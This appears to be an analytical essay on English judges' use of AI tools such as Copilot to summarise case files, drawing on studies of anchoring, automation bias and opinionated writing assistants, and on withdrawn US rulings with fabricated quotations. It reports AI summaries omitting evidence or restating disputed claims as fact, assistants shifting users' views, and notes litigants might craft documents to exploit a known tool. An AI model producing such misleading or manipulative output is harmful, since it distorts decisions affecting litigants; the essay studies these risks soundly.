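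*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes an experiment in which 52 German legal professionals rolled dice to produce the prosecutor's sentencing demand in a shoplifting case. The dice were loaded to give a total of either three or nine. Those who rolled nine imposed nearly eight months on average, and those who rolled three imposed just over five, although they all knew that the number came from dice. A damages figure from an approved court tool will probably influence judges too, since even a random number influenced these participants.

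An AI summary can steer a judge even if it contains no number or recommendation. Suppose the scaffolder with the broken ankle says he can no longer work at height, but a physiotherapist's note on page 214 records that he climbed a ladder in June. The summary might omit the note, or put it last, after three pages on his pain. It might also shorten "he says he cannot work at height" to "he cannot work at height". The judge would then start the hearing believing something the defendant disputes.

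Language models do make that last kind of change. Peters and Chin-Yee studied 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to turn a limited finding into a broad claim, and asking them to be accurate did not fix the problem. Such errors may be more or less common in summaries of legal files, but a summary could easily omit a phrase like "the claimant says".

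Help with drafting can also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a later survey had moved towards it. Judges have heard both sides argue before they write, so the effect on them may be smaller.

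### Experts who decide with AI advice

Training and experience help, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
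| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, although they were looking at the image itself, much as a judge might read the underlying documents. But nobody argued with them. In court, if there is a hearing and the losing side has a lawyer, that lawyer has a strong reason to point out what the summary missed.

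*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from an experiment with real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation on whether to demand cash bail. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge.

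So judges do not accept every recommendation. But the Wisconsin tool was a simple formula, and its advice was easy to recognise as advice and set aside. A summary is harder to ignore because the judge uses it to find out what the case is about. The most relevant evidence for the English rule would be a UK test of whether judges catch AI errors, and Sargeant found no such test.

### Whether warnings, explanations or deciding first help

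The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary relies heavily on warnings, and in its October 2025 guidance it tells judges that wrong answers from AI "are not infrequent". Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study with more than 2,500 participants. Telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce its influence on them. A judge may likewise believe an AI summary despite knowing that such summaries can mislead.

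*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people received AI advice on several tasks, including questions from the American law school entrance test. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. A page reference is more useful to a judge than an explanation because it leads back to the evidence, but it can't lead to evidence that the summary leaves out.

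There is better support for having judges form a view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of slowing people down, including making them decide before seeing the AI's answer. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, which would be a problem for any court that let each judge choose whether to see the AI's answer before deciding.

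In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right. Courts might accept this drawback of committing first, because a judge who resists the AI's advice is still making the decision. Birss follows this order by showing Copilot only finished judgments, but a summary normally comes at the start, before the judge has formed a view.

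### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

The best documented English example is the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Eleven taxpayers were appealing over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. They wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over five categories of documents. Judge Christopher McNall granted most of that request without a hearing on 22 August 2025.

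He wrote at the end of the decision that he had, for the first time, used AI to produce it. He had used Copilot Chat mainly for summaries of the documents, which he regarded as no more than a first draft and whose accuracy he had confirmed to his own satisfaction. He had kept it out of his legal research. He thought the case suited AI because both sides' positions were entirely in writing, and he did not have to hear live evidence or assess anyone's honesty.

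McNall also wrote that weighing the arguments and framing the order had been entirely his work. He cited an Upper Tribunal ruling that a fair reading of a decision must show that the judge used independent judgment. His reasons show this in places. For example, he noticed that he had not seen HMRC's own statement of its case, and he listed five possible explanations for letters missing from its disclosure. A judge who had only skimmed a summary would probably not have done so.

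He did not describe how he checked the summaries or how long it took. His decision depended partly on his doubts about HMRC's search, which he had partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that HMRC had not listed. If a summary had left those documents out and he had missed the omission, he might have ordered less. The parties knew the file and could have spotted the omission, but they apparently learned about the AI only from the decision.

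AI output is much easier to check when the judge has already written the judgment. Cripps' *AI in the family courts* (2026) describes *Re B*, a case about the care of a child whose parents both had learning difficulties. Judge Hesford used a secure system based on Copilot to turn her finished judgment into a simple narrative and a list of bullet points, and attached both. She knew what the original meant, so she could tell whether the short versions were faithful to it.

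Even then, simplifying can change the meaning. The Australian judge Kyrou (2026), who heads the country's Administrative Review Tribunal, said in a speech that edits for clarity may "alter legal meaning", and that Copilot's proofreading can go beyond correcting typing errors. For example, simplifying could turn "the court is not satisfied that the father hit the child" into "the father did not hit the child", which means something different, and a parent might read only the simple version.

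### Two American rulings that nobody checked properly

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company, CorMedix. One of the company's lawyers then wrote to say that the ruling contained quotations not found in the cited cases and misreported the outcomes of some cases. Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law and relied on statements attributed to witnesses who had made none.

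The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. In New Jersey, a law student on a placement had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of the judge's office and the law school. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. In both cases the draft went onto the public record before the office's usual review.

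These rulings reveal little about how well judges check AI output, because nobody fully checked the drafts. But they show that a busy office can skip the check or issue the wrong draft, regardless of its policy. Neals responded with a written policy on AI. Wingate began to require a second, independent review of every draft, with copies of the cited cases attached.

English judges are already supposed to discuss AI with any staff who use it for them. That advice would have helped in Mississippi, but many English judges have no personal clerk, so nobody else would see the draft. The County Court cannot afford a second reader.

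Lawyers caught both American rulings quickly because a false quotation is easy to prove. A summary that left out the physiotherapist's note would contain no false quotation or nonexistent case. If the judge never mentioned the ladder, the losing side might think the judge had read the note and given it no weight. Known AI errors are therefore probably a biased sample, with too many invented citations and too few misleading summaries.

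### What full checking costs

Suppose the file in the scaffolder's claim has 300 pages and the judge reads 30 pages an hour, so reading it all takes ten hours. An AI summary takes 20 minutes to read and contains 120 statements. Checking one statement against the file takes three minutes.

| Method | Time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole file without AI | 10 hours | The judge's own oversights |
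| Read the summary and check all 120 statements | 6 hours 20 minutes | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Read the summary and check 30 statements at random | 1 hour 50 minutes | Omissions, and errors among the other 90 statements |
| Read the summary and then the whole file | 10 hours 20 minutes | The judge's own oversights, and the summary's influence |

Checking every statement in the summary takes a judge 3 hours 40 minutes less than reading the file, but the judge would not find the note about the ladder. A longer summary would be more likely to include the note but would take longer to check. Checking about 193 statements would take as long as reading the file.

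Checking a random sample is quick but unreliable. If one of the 120 statements is seriously wrong, checking 30 of them gives the judge a 25% chance of finding it. If three are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 58%. The judge would do better to check the statements that matter most, but may not know which those are after reading only the summary.

The guidance does not allow either shortcut, because judges must always read the underlying documents. A judge who follows it still spends the ten hours, and the summary adds 20 minutes. The judge may recover some of that time by reading faster, since they already know the outline. Reading just over 31 pages an hour instead of 30 would make up the 20 minutes. But if the judge reads faster by skimming whatever the summary treated as minor, the time saved comes from the inattention that the rule is meant to prevent.

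The judge can save time more reliably afterwards, when writing up the background. If that normally takes two hours and correcting an AI draft takes 45 minutes, the judge saves 55 minutes after subtracting the time spent reading the summary. That is about 8% of the 12 hours that reading and writing would otherwise take. McNall's use of summaries as a first draft is consistent with this.

The real figures will differ, and a judge who returns to a file after three months may find a summary far more useful than assumed here. But if a court reported that AI had halved the time judges spent preparing cases, the most likely explanation would be that the judges were no longer reading the whole file.

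### How little the public can see

Outsiders cannot test any of this, because the judges have published no results from their pilots. Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to HMCTS, criticises this lack of openness in *Delegated by Default?*, a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, quotes her complaint that judges' uses of Copilot have been "emerging piecemeal" through guidance, policy documents and speeches instead of a published process. Byrom also points out that Microsoft says people should not use Copilot in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights.

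Suppliers often write such warnings to protect themselves, and a judge who uses Copilot to find an old email affects nobody's rights. But a summary of the evidence in a care case may influence the judge who decides where the child will live. If Copilot's maker advises against that use, the warning is at least a reason to ask who has tested Copilot for it.

Byrom argues more broadly that courts have come to depend on privately owned technology by default, because of tight budgets and the poor results of a £1 billion programme to digitise the courts. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*, a short notice of the report, lists governance, transparency and consumer protection among the report's recommended improvements. Private ownership also makes review harder, because the supplier may replace a version of a tool after a judge has learned where it tends to go wrong.

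*Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that only seven of the 45 tools in Sargeant's review had any public evaluation data, and that evaluators had not measured fairness or whether people understood what was happening in their cases. Even a good pilot would not cover judges' informal use of AI, which Sargeant notes is outside any pilot process.

The position statement, published after Sargeant's review, addresses some of this through its steering group and its pilots, which tested how much human checking the tools needed. Byrom's complaint about piecemeal policy is weaker now that one public document describes the process.

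The complaint about evidence is as strong as before. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentions any commitment to publish the group's assessments or the pilots' error rates. The judges may have good reason to keep some details private, because a litigant who knew the exact tool and instructions could write documents to exploit them. But they could still publish how many planted errors a group of judges found in a set of AI summaries, and how long the judges took.

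### Whether judges must tell the parties

McNall chose to disclose his use of AI, although he acknowledged that judges generally don't have to. Neither press account of the position statement mentions a new duty to disclose.

Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule than judges. The Civil Justice Council has recommended that witnesses declare their use of AI, and *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that one judge has already told experts to be open about it. The difference is partly justified, because an expert's report is evidence and the other side has to know whose opinion it is before challenging it. But the parties have much the same interest in knowing whose reasoning is in the judgment.

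Judges have some reason to be wary of disclosure, because a bare statement that "AI assisted with this judgment" would give the losing party a grievance but no useful information. McNall's disclosure was better because it named the tool and the task. Without that kind of disclosure, a party who suspects that the judge relied on a bad summary has almost no way to find out. In the American cases, the public learned how the errors had arisen only after a senator asked.

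Judges also cannot disclose AI use they don't know about. Kyrou doubts that judges always know when they are using AI, because ordinary software may include AI features that its supplier has not disclosed. Kyrou's tribunal has a simpler rule for its non-judicial members, who may not put any case information into generative AI or ask it for feedback on their reasons, even finished ones. This rule leaves much less to disclose, but it would rule out Birss's consistency checks and Hesford's plain summaries for the parents.

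The court could also show the parties the summary before the judge relies on it, as the American Arbitration Association does in its construction cases. The parties know the file, and each has a reason to look for omissions that hurt their side. This would add a few days, and lawyers might argue over the wording. But even without a lawyer, Tom Marsh would notice at once if the summary left out his denial that Anna Reid ever phoned him.
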